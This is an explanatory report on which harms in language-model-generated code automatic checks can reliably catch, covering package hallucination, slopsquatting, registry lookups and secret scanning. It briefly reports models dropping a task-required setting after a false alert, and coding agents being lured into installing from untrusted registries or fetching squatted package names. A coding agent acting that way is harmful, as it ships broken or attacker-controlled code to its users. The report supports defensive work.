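# Which harmful code outputs can be caught by reliable automatic checks

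## How to judge whether a harm can be checked automatically

Automatic checking of generated code means running a program over code written by a language model, before anyone executes or ships it, to find out whether that code would do harm. The simplest checkers look up a name in a list, while the most elaborate ones model how data moves through a whole application. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for wanting such checkers, which is that generated code now enters production pipelines with less human review.

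Whether such a checker deserves trust depends on the harm in question, and generated code can do harm in at least six ways.

| Kind of harm | One line of code | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")` | A visitor who types SQL into the name field can rewrite the query |
| Leaked secret | `conn = connect(user="admin", password="m7Qz-vale-19")` | Anyone who can read the file has a working password |
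| Licence violation | `float inv_sqrt(float x) { /* body identical to a GPL file */ }` | A company ships copied code without meeting the terms of its licence |
| Fabricated dependency | `pip install json-schema-fastguard` | No registry holds the package, so an attacker can claim the name |
| Destructive command | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | If the variable is empty, the shell deletes from the root of the disk |
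| Malware and sabotage | `if date.today().year > 2027: shutil.rmtree(ledger_dir)` | The program erases the accounts on a date that its author picked |

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public numbered list of known kinds of software weakness, and the SQL injection in the table is CWE-89. The package name in the table is made up, but *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes how models do name packages that do not exist, which lets an attacker publish malicious code under the invented name. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) found that models also invent web domains, GitHub accounts and build plugins. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) notes that models have reproduced large blocks of public code word for word, including copyright notices.

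These kinds overlap. The CWE also lists hard-coded passwords, and a saboteur can plant an SQL injection that looks exactly like an honest mistake. It is still useful to distinguish them, because each takes different evidence to establish.

### External, deterministic and reliable

A check can have any one of these properties without the other two, but people who say that a tool "verifies" generated code often don't distinguish between them.

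An external check is a test that something other than the model applies to the model's output or to that output's effects. Lunghi and colleagues make the same distinction for feedback. A model that criticises and rewrites its own draft gives itself internal feedback, while a separate analyser gives external feedback. An external check doesn't automatically share the model's blind spots, but it can still be wrong. For example, a second language model that grades the first one's code is also an external check.

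A deterministic check gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same input, rules and records. Language models often don't. Lunghi and colleagues found that the output of models served over the internet varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so they ran each experiment with those models three times. Determinism lets an auditor reproduce a verdict, but the verdict can change if the records do. For example, a lookup that fails today will succeed tomorrow if someone registers the package overnight.

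A check is reliable for a given harm if it misses few harmful outputs and enough of its alarms are real that people keep acting on them. How many misses are acceptable depends on how much damage a miss would do.

A Semgrep rule that flags every call to `memset` is deterministic but unreliable. Semgrep is a static analyser, a tool that looks for defects in code without running it, and it works mainly by matching patterns in the source text. `memset` is a C function that fills a block of memory with a chosen value. The rule addresses a real problem, because programmers use `memset` to wipe passwords from memory and a compiler may remove the call as pointless. But the rule doesn't check whether the memory holds anything sensitive. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran Semgrep on 19,744 snapshots of open-source C and C++ code, about half of them vulnerable and half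 fixed. The rule fired on 3,837 vulnerable snapshots and 3,932 fixed ones. It would flag the same files on every run, but it distinguishes vulnerable code from fixed code no better than chance.

That result has two caveats. People wrote most of this code, and an alarm on a fixed snapshot may point to another real defect that nobody recorded. Even so, the rule is not a reliable signal of the recorded vulnerabilities.

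### Counting what passes

Compare a check's verdict with the truth and there are four possible results. A true positive is a harmful output that the check flags, and a false positive is a harmless output that it flags. A false negative is a harmful output that passes, and a true negative is a harmless output that passes. Two ratios follow:

- Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the check flags: true positives divided by all harmful outputs.
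- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful: true positives divided by all flagged outputs.

Anyone deciding whether to run code that passed the check also needs the residual rate, which is the share of passing outputs that are harmful. They can calculate it from the other two numbers and the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful.

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *p* the precision, and take *N* outputs. Then *bN* of them are harmful. The check flags *brN* of these and lets *b*(1 − *r*)*N* through. Since a share *p* of all flags are correct, the total number of flags is *brN*/*p*, which leaves *N*(1 − *br*/*p*) outputs that pass. Divide the harmful outputs that pass by all the outputs that pass, and *N* cancels:

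residual rate = *b*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *br*/*p*)

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful, so *b* is 0.2. The check has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.75.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Passed | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The check caught most of the harmful outputs, but 80 of the 840 outputs it passed are harmful, a residual rate of about 9.5%. Without the check, the rate would have been one in five.

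If a check's precision equals the base rate, the denominator becomes 1 − *r*, the recall cancels, and the residual rate is still *b*. The check's flags are then right no more often than random picks, so the code it passes is as likely to be vulnerable as the original set, however much it flags. The `memset` rule came close to this. Its recall was 39%, but the vulnerable share was 50.0% before the rule ran and 50.3% among the snapshots it passed. Better analysers do lower the rate in generated code, but only modestly. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), 39% of samples were vulnerable, and CodeQL's recall of 0.34 and precision of 0.67 give a residual rate of about 32%.

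Precision also depends on the base rate, so a figure measured on a benchmark may not hold in a workplace. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when network intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. The same arithmetic applies to rare harms in code. Suppose one output in 10,000 is malicious, and a check catches 90% of malicious outputs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, it flags 90 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so the people reviewing the alarms will soon stop reading them. On a test set in which half the samples were malicious, the same check would have a precision of about 99%.

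All of these numbers depend on knowing whether each output is really harmful, which is hard to establish for some harms. Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, label the same 50 generated programs as secure or not. The engineers agreed on 33. One called 30 programs secure and the other 17, so a checker's measured recall would depend quite heavily on which engineer's labels were used.

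### What a check can rest on

Much of the difference between checkers comes from the kind of evidence behind the verdict.

The most reliable checks use an authoritative record of the fact in question. For example, a check can look up whether a package exists in PyPI, Python's public registry. *WildCode Revisited* used the official PyPI and npm lists to find invented packages. Similarly, the service that issued a password or key can confirm whether it still works. A record only covers certain facts, so PyPI's list can show that a package exists but not that it is safe.

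A syntactic pattern is a feature of the text itself, such as a call to a named function or a string that starts with a known key prefix. A program can find such a pattern exactly, but the pattern may not reliably indicate harm, which is why the `memset` rule failed.

Other harms depend on what the program does when it runs. The SQL example depends on whether a stranger's text can reach the query uncleaned. An analyser can only approximate this, typically by working out which functions call which others and following the data along those calls. Reflection, a feature that lets a program choose what to call while it runs, can hide some of the calls. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) points out that one missing call can cause either a missed flaw or a false alarm. In the SQL example, the analyser misses a real flaw if the missing call hides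 the path from the stranger's text to the query, and raises a false alarm if it hides the function that cleans the text.

Last, judging code may require knowing its purpose, which the code does not contain. One Semgrep rule flags web servers that listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which means all of the machine's network connections. This setting is often a mistake, but Lunghi and colleagues used a benchmark whose task required it, because the tests could not reach the server otherwise. The line of code is the same in both cases, so a check would need the task description to tell them apart. When the researchers passed the false alert to the models, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

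The ledger-deleting line in the first table is a harder case of the same problem. It carries out a data retention policy in one company and is a time bomb in another. Code that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes without any change to its text is called dual-use code.

### Rice's theorem

Checks on behaviour have a mathematical limit. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". This means that if a yes-or-no question about what programs do when they run has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program and always finish.

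The argument is short. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the question "does this program ever delete the customer database?" Take any other program, A. Write a new program that first runs A inside a sealed simulator, with no access to the database, and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database exactly when A finishes, so the perfect checker would also reveal whether A finishes, whatever A may be. Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that. (Fred Cohen later proved a related result about computer viruses.)

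An analyser that accepts arbitrary programs therefore can't be automatic, certain to terminate and exact all at once. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon explain that it can have only two of the three properties. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024), an analysis that allows for more behaviour than the program has will report flaws that do not exist, and one that covers less will miss real flaws. The remaining option is to give no answer on some programs, by timing out or returning "unknown". Tool builders can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, as *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) notes, but no setting eliminates both for a general analyser of behaviour.

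The theorem rules out less than it may seem to. It does not give an error rate. An analyser that failed on one realistic program in a million would be consistent with it, so only measurement can show how good a particular tool is. The theorem also does not apply to exact checks of syntax, such as whether a file contains a call to `memset`, because these depend on the program's text. And it concerns a single procedure for all programs, so it can still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe.

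Another way to make automatic checks reliable is to restrict the language. A plain configuration file has no loops and calls no functions, so a checker can compare each setting with a written rule and finish. Type systems do something similar for full programming languages by accepting only programs that follow certain rules of form, which guarantee that certain errors cannot occur. They also reject some harmless programs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of `fun x -> x x`, a function that applies its argument to itself, which the type systems in practical use reject.

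### Four questions and four grades

All this comes down to four questions to ask of any harm.

1. Does a rule or record settle it from the output? If two competent reviewers could look at the same file and both reasonably disagree about whether it is harmful, because they assume different purposes, then no rule over the text will settle it.
2. Does the tool implement that rule for this case? Often it does not. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, covered only a subset of the CWE classes under study. In Tang and colleagues' trial, CodeQL's 2021 list of queries for C and C++ lacked one for use-after-free errors that the 2024 list included. A clean report can also mean that the tool never examined the code: Semgrep scanned no file at all in 109 of the snapshots, and 79% of its cases carried parser or timeout warnings although every run reported success.
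3. How much harm passes? The answer is the residual rate, measured on outputs like the ones in use, together with their number. A residual rate of 1% sounds small, but at 50,000 accepted outputs a month it comes to 500 harmful ones.
4. What else could settle the rest? Candidates include a reviewer who knows the task, a trial run in isolation, a language in which the flaw cannot be written, and a change to the model itself.

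The answers place a harm in one of four grades.

- *Settled*: a rule or record decides every case, and the tool applies it. What remains is bugs in the tool and records that are out of date.
- *Settled within a stated scope*: the same holds for a named language, file format or set of rules, and the check offers nothing beyond it. The statement of scope is part of the grade, since a user who forgets it will take silence for safety.
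- *Partly caught*: the check removes some of the harm and leaves a residual rate too high to ignore.
- *Not checkable from the code*: the same text can be harmful or harmless depending on facts that it does not contain.

A single harm can get two grades. A registry's records show whether it holds a package with a given name, but whether that is the package the developer meant depends on the developer's purpose. An attacker who registers an invented name is counting on people to check only that the package exists.

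## Checking that named packages exist and are the intended ones

A simple registry lookup can find a fabricated dependency. If PyPI returns a 404 error for a name, it has no package to install under that name. It is harder to work out which name to look up, and harder still to decide whether a package that does exist is the one the task needs.

### The procedure

The check has five steps, all of which must finish before the install begins, because installing a package can run its code (*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, 2026).

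1. Collect the names. They appear in import statements, in install commands, and in manifests, which are files such as `requirements.txt` or `package.json` that list a project's dependencies.
2. Turn import names into package names. Drop the modules that come with the language, then translate the rest. For example, code that contains `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`.
3. Look up each package name in the registry that the installer will use.
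4. Compare the names with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package already in use, or with an allowlist of packages that someone has approved.
5. Install what passed, and hold the rest for a person to review.

Suppose a model writes a tool that reads tables out of PDF invoices, for a company with an internal package called `acme-billing`.

| What the model wrote | Name to look up | Result | Verdict |
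|---|---|---|---|
| `import json` | none | Comes with Python | Accept |
| `import cv2` | `opencv-python` | On PyPI and in the lockfile | Accept |
| `from PIL import Image` | `Pillow` | On PyPI and in the lockfile | Accept |
| `pip install acme-billing` | `acme-billing` | 404 on PyPI, present in the company's registry | Accept from the company's registry only |
| `pip install json-schema-fastguard` | `json-schema-fastguard` | 404 in both registries | Reject |
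| `pip install tabula` | `tabula` | On PyPI, but not in the lockfile | Hold for review |

The last line names the wrong package. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) reports that `tabula` is a formatter for plain-text tables, last released in November 2012. The package that reads PDFs is `tabula-py`. The first three steps don't flag the mistake, and the fourth flags it only because the project has never used `tabula` before.

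With coding agents, the check can run earlier. *YUL* (2026) describes a checker that inspects a manifest when the agent writes to it, before any install command runs. Checking at this point also covers files such as GitHub Actions workflows, which name dependencies but have no install command.

### Where the lookup errs

Most errors come from looking up the wrong string. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a checker for small models run locally. Its first version searched the model's whole reply and mistook words like "github" and "python" in ordinary sentences for package names. On 79% of prompts, the model ran out of retries before the checker accepted an answer. That fell to 57% when the checker read only the code, and to 30% after the researchers added a table of 24 import names and fixed a software mismatch. The three sets of prompts were small and only partly the same, so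 the size of each improvement is uncertain.

Researchers have made the same mistakes when measuring how often models invent packages. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting Python's own modules as invented packages can inflate a model's measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

Import statements and install commands also need different treatment. `import PIL` is correct code, but `pip install pil` fetches whatever package someone has registered as `pil`. Raj and Sahu's checker treats them the same. It looks up the raw name first and uses its table only after a 404, so that an attacker can't use the table to get past the later checks. Because PyPI has a package called `pil`, the checker never used the table for that name. `pil` accounts for 36 of the checker's 90 flags on existing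 packages, and many of those 36 are probably false alarms about correct imports.

No table of import names can be complete, because nobody controls module names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) note in *We Have a Package for You!* that different packages may contain modules of the same name, so a snippet alone does not determine which packages it needs. A manifest or install command is better evidence where there is one.

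Private packages cause false alarms because a public registry returns 404 for a company's internal names. They also allow a more serious problem, dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers an internal name publicly and the installer fetches the public copy. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* describes how this happened to PyTorch, a machine-learning library. An attacker's public package took the name of an internal dependency, `torchtriton`, and stole SSH keys from people who ran the standard install. An existence check would have passed the package. Tying each internal name to the internal registry prevents this, because the installer then never looks for the name elsewhere.

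An out-of-date mirror (a local copy of a registry) may lack a new package or still hold one that the registry has removed as malware. For example, earlier versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) relied on package lists from 2025. When Churilov checked 2,464 supposedly invented names against the live registries, 161 belonged to packages that had existed before the models named them.

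The checker must also query the right registry. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented were valid names on npm, the JavaScript registry, so a checker that accepts a match in any registry would pass them.

A timeout or server error doesn't show that a package is missing. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two lookup methods both returned a 404, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A checker that runs before an install can't wait that long, but it can block the install when the result is unclear.

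### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues ran the largest early study, which USENIX Security published in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They collected package names from install commands in the code, and asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task. They then compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the list for their language. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. The study found 205,474 distinct invented names. These rates are lower bounds, because someone may already have registered some invented names, which would put them on the lists.

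Many of these errors recur, which makes them useful to an attacker. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% never reappeared.

Newer models still invent packages. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages named did not exist, and 2.15% to 3.39% of responses contained at least one invented package. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of the packages it named, so the best rate has barely changed, although DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from imports and install commands and did not ask the models to list packages. The prompts had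 also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers one of these could reach users of every provider in the study. But not all of them can be registered. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of the list and said its rules left 41 of the Python names available.

The rate also depends on the prompt. Djire and colleagues tested open models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that prompts containing made-up package names raised the rate by as much as 45 percentage points. A rate measured on ordinary questions is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a model that reads instructions written by strangers.

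Churilov did not test agents that can query a registry while they work. Such agents could do much better, but the evidence for this is anecdotal so far. For example, *an ai skill for skeptical dependency management* (2026) describes Claude suggesting Ruby packages that did not exist, and presents an instruction file that makes the agent check the Ruby registry first.

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to stop two open models from inventing package names. For retrieval, they added descriptions of relevant real packages to the prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether its packages were valid and had it try again if not. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on answers without invented packages. The table shows the share of packages that were invented.

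| Model | No method | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning helped most, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Djire and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the rate of invented packages in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. Even in the best result in the table, about one package in 40 is invented. A registry lookup catches invented packages that nobody has registered, without changing the model.

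### Slopsquatting

The lookup no longer catches an invented package name once someone registers it. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" in April 2025 for publishing malware under names that models invent.

By January 2026, the package name `react-codeshift` appeared in 237 GitHub repositories, although no such package had ever existed. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traces it to a single commit in October 2025. The commit added 47 machine-written "skills", files of instructions for coding agents, which other people then copied.

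On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the name himself and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and then between one and four a day. In his experience, a package that nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and none after that. He concludes from the continued downloads that agents were following the copied instructions. This inference is reasonable, but download counts don't identify who is downloading. `react-codeshift` would have failed an existence check until Eriksen registered it, and has passed since.

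The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered an unclaimed package name that published documentation already pointed to. In less than an hour, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server.

Churilov measured how often people register package names that models invent. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models wrote them, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to keep attackers out. Part of Churilov's list had leaked online by accident. The leaked names were not registered noticeably more often, but the study was too small to detect a rise smaller than about tenfold.

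These figures give a rough residual rate for the existence check. The highest base rate among the five models is 5.02%. Recall is about 98.9% if 25 of 2,282 invented names now pass, and precision is 1 if every 404 is correct. The formula then gives a residual rate of about 0.06%, which means that about six in every 10,000 names that pass the check are invented, compared with about 500 in 10,000 without it.

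That is a large improvement, but attackers could make the true figure worse. The calculation assumes that the registered names come up no more often than the others, but an attacker would choose the common ones. It also leaves out any name an attacker had registered before the test, because Churilov counted those packages as existing. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

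### Age, downloads, publisher and similar names

A checker can look for signs that an existing package is suspicious. Each of the usual signs catches some bad packages but misses others and flags some harmless ones.

A recent registration date is suspicious, because a squatter registers a name only after models start inventing it. But every legitimate package is new at first, and an attacker can wait until the registration is no longer recent, because models keep inventing many of the same names. An age check would also not catch `tabula`, which has been on PyPI since at least 2012.

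Low download counts have a similar weakness as a warning sign, because models' mistakes also produce downloads. Root.cz reports that Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security published an empty package called `huggingface-cli` as an experiment, using a name that models kept suggesting instead of the real `huggingface_hub`. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, so a rule based on popularity might well have accepted it.

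After the lookup, Raj and Sahu's checker applies a classifier trained on features of the name and the registry entry. Two features related to the publisher, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, account for 82% of the classifier's signal. An attacker can easily add a second maintainer or a GitHub link. Half of the checker's 179 flags were for packages that exist on PyPI, which Raj and Sahu take as evidence that squatted names and poor imitations are common. However, the flagged packages include Mozilla's `taskgraph` as well as the doubtful `pil` flags, so squatted names and imitations probably make up less than half of the flags. The reported accuracy is also uncertain, because the test sets held only 2 to 12 invented names per model.

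Similarity to a well-known name is a good test for typosquatting, where the attacker relies on someone mistyping a name. It works less well for names that models invent. In Spracklen and colleagues' data, only 13.4% of invented names were within two character edits of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. Of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one edit from a real package and 81 were within two. But Churilov points out that a match within two edits means little when npm holds about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000. Many legitimate packages also have names similar to those of other packages.

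None of these signs shows which package the developer wanted. They are useful for deciding which new packages a reviewer should look at first, but they are too weak to justify approving a package automatically.

### Deciding which packages to allow

Stronger protection comes from restricting what the installer will accept or what the model can write.

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost |
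|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist: the installer accepts only packages that a person has approved | Invented names, even if an attacker has registered them | Approved packages that are wrong for the task or that turn malicious later | Someone must review every addition |
| Curated registry: the installer can reach only a company registry of approved packages | The same, plus dependency confusion | The same | Someone must run the registry and bring in updates |
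| Cooling-off period: the installer refuses any package or version younger than, say, 14 days | Malware that other people report within that time | Old packages that are wrong for the task, and malware that nobody has reported | Security fixes arrive late unless someone exempts them |
| Restricted generation: the model can write only package names from a list | Names that are not on the list | Squatted names, if the list is a copy of a public registry | The operator needs control over how the model generates text |

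The reliability of an allowlist depends on how packages get onto it. Spracklen and colleagues reject a list of everything in the registry, because an attacker can get onto it by publishing a package. They think a curated list would work better but call it "blunt and reactive", since someone has to keep it up to date. That objection is fair for a public chatbot, whose users may need any package, but it matters less for a company whose projects share a few hundred dependencies and seldom add one.

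A cooling-off period relies on other people finding the malware first. That works best for a bad update to a popular package, which many people will install and some will examine. A package with a squatted name may have few users, so malware in it could well go unnoticed until after the period ends.

Restricted generation limits the model to package names on a list as it writes. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names in this way and claims to eliminate invented ones entirely. Even if that claim holds, a list copied from a public registry would still admit squatted names, as the lookup does. With a curated list, the method would mostly stop the model from proposing packages that the installer would refuse anyway.

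Any control should check a package's source as well as its name, because an allowlist of names doesn't help if the agent can choose the registry. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that coding agents installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time. It also found that a short security prompt, combined with a deterministic check of names, sources and versions before each install, prevented most of these installs. Other tools block packages listed in a database of known malware, which helps only after someone has reported the package.

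An automatic check can therefore settle whether a package exists in the registries that the installer uses, as long as the checker has the right names. Checking the code can't establish whether the package is the intended one. A company can avoid most of that problem by installing only approved packages, from sources it has fixed in advance. Someone who knows the task then has to judge only the new names, which is how a reviewer would catch `tabula`.

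## Finding secrets in generated code, including memorised ones

A checker has to identify secrets, meaning credentials such as API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys, from the text of the code, because no public registry lists them the way package registries list package names. It can then sometimes check with the service that issued a credential whether it still works.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

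Many services give their credentials a fixed format. For example, an AWS access key ID is `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A scanner can find strings in that format with the regular expression `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}`, written in a compact notation for text patterns. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, wrote patterns for 18 kinds of credential and inspected up to 100 matching GitHub files for each. On average, 99.2% of the matches were correct, and the lowest figure was 87%, for eBay client IDs. They could not use GitHub's code search to count the credentials that the patterns missed.

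A pattern match shows only that a string has the right format. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) found that a typical pattern for Stripe payment keys also accepts `sk_live_` followed by a row of ones. A pattern also misses any secret written in a format it doesn't cover. GitHub (2025) had to add detection for its own tokens encoded in Base64, which changes the text of the whole string.

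For strings with no known shape, scanners often measure randomness. Shannon entropy, in bits per character, is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the string that each distinct character takes up. Huang and colleagues give the example of a fake AWS key that continues with twelve Xs and four Bs. Its entropy is 0.81 bits, while the strings that matched their patterns averaged 4.46. They threw out anything below about 2.3.

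Entropy works well for removing such obvious fakes, but it is bad at picking real secrets out of ordinary code. Basak and colleagues compare `ThisIsAReallyLongString` with a 47-character jumble of letters and digits. The formula gives the English phrase a score of 4.09 and the jumble 4.12. (The paper swaps the two scores, but the gap is tiny either way.) Scanners also flag the identifiers Git gives to each saved change, because these look as random as a key.

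Context rules check the text around the string. A scanner may require a word such as "token" or the provider's name nearby, and may discard strings that contain "EXAMPLE". These rules can cause both false alarms and missed secrets. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, flagged `add-a-file-using-the-` as a GitLab token because it appeared in a web address containing "gitlab". Another scanner, Whispers, looked for names ending in "key" or "token" and missed secrets whose names followed other patterns.

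Some scanners finish with a live test. TruffleHog sends AWS a `GetCallerIdentity` request to find out whether a suspected key is active.

### Tokens that carry a checksum

A service can make its credentials much easier to recognise by building a checksum into them. GitHub's old tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters, which nothing in the text distinguished from other encoded data. In March 2021 it replaced them, as GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) records. A classic personal access token now has three parts:

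- the prefix `ghp_`
- 30 random letters and digits
- a six-character checksum.

GitHub computes the checksum with CRC32, a standard algorithm that turns any text into a number between 0 and 2³² − 1. It then writes that number in base 62, using the ten digits and the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. The source code of KeyHog, a secret scanner, shows that the calculation covers only the 30 random characters, so a scanner can repeat it without contacting GitHub.

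A toy token with a shorter body shows the arithmetic. Let the prefix be `toy_` and the body `123456789`.

1. The CRC32 of the body is 3,421,780,262.
2. In base 62 this number has the digits 3, 45, 35, 27, 22 and 14.
3. If the symbols run from 0 to 9, then A to Z, then a to z, those digits become `3jZRME`.
4. The full token is `toy_1234567893jZRME`.

A scanner splits off the last six characters, recomputes the checksum from the body and compares the result with those six characters. Changing any one character of the body makes the comparison fail.

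Only one of the 62⁶ (about 56.8 billion) possible checksums is correct for each token body. A random string with the right prefix, length and alphabet therefore has a 1 in 56.8 billion chance of passing. A scanner checking a million such strings a day would wrongly accept about one every 155 years. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring false positives down to 0.5%, so the checksum removes nearly all the rest. npm tokens use the same design, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format*.

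Anyone can compute the checksum, unlike a signature, so anyone can make a realistic fake that passes. The checksum also doesn't help if the scanner has the wrong pattern, and formats change. BoostSecurity's *GitHub Token* lists fine-grained personal access tokens as `github_pat_` followed by 82 characters. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began replacing the tokens it issues to installed apps and automated workflows. The old tokens had 40 characters. The new ones still start with `ghs_`, but their length varies around 520 characters and they contain a signed record that outside software cannot validate. BoostSecurity's page still gives the pattern `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` for these tokens, which may not match the new ones.

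Checksummed tokens belong in the grade "settled within a stated scope". The scope is a list of formats that someone has to keep current.

### Passwords have no format

The connection line in the first section's table contained the password `m7Qz-vale-19`. It has no prefix, no fixed length and no checksum, and no provider has published a pattern for it. Its entropy is 3.42 bits per character, lower than that of `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, so a threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag that phrase. Short strings can't score much higher, because a string of *n* characters has at most log₂ *n* bits of entropy per character, which is 3.58 for 12 characters.

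Models do write hard-coded passwords. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) cites an earlier study in which Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, produced vulnerable code in all three scenarios that tested for hard-coded logins.

For passwords, checking where a string appears in the code works better than checking what it looks like. A rule can flag any literal text assigned to a variable or argument called `password`, however random or plain the text is. The model can then rewrite the line to read the password from an environment variable or a credential store. The rule will flag harmless placeholders in tests, and it will catch only some passwords because it misses calls like `connect("admin", "m7Qz-vale-19")`, where no label marks the second argument as a password.

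### Measured accuracy

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public GitHub repositories. Researchers had already labelled 97,479 suspicious strings in these repositories by hand and found 15,084 true secrets, 4,457 of them distinct. The table shows six of the nine tools. Recall here means the share of distinct secrets that a tool found anywhere in the right repository.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall, all secrets | Recall, passwords |
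|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 23% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 85% |
| An unnamed commercial tool | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 57% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 17% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | 67% | 55% |

(The paper's text puts the recall of GitHub's scanner at 6%, but its own counts, 1,606 of 4,457, give 36%.)

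GitHub's scanner raised few alarms and most were right, but it missed nearly two thirds of the secrets. Gitleaks found 88% of them, but raised one false alarm, or slightly more, for every true one. The 88% is probably too high, because the benchmark's builders used Gitleaks and TruffleHog to collect the strings, so the test was unlikely to include secrets that neither tool could recognise. The password column is based on only 60 distinct passwords.

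Scanners missed some secrets for simple reasons. ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets. TruffleHog had no rule for the keys of certain services. Running two scanners is worthwhile because different tools miss different secrets. For example, TruffleHog found 334 secrets that neither Gitleaks nor SpectralOps reported.

These figures are out of date, since the tools tested are from 2023 or earlier and their makers have had years to change the rules. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to turn candidate credentials into numerical features, then trains a classifier on those features to recognise real credentials. This might help with passwords, but a learned classifier gives no guarantee for any stated format. MongoDB's *Benchmark Comparison* tests the company's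 own scanner, Kingfisher, against three others, but it reports speed and network traffic, not precision or recall.

The latest figures on AI-assisted code come from GitGuardian, the company behind ggshield, which sells secret scanning and so gains from alarming numbers. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. The rate seems to be the number of secrets per hundred commits, not the share of commits that contain one, because dividing 28.65 million secrets by the year's 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%.

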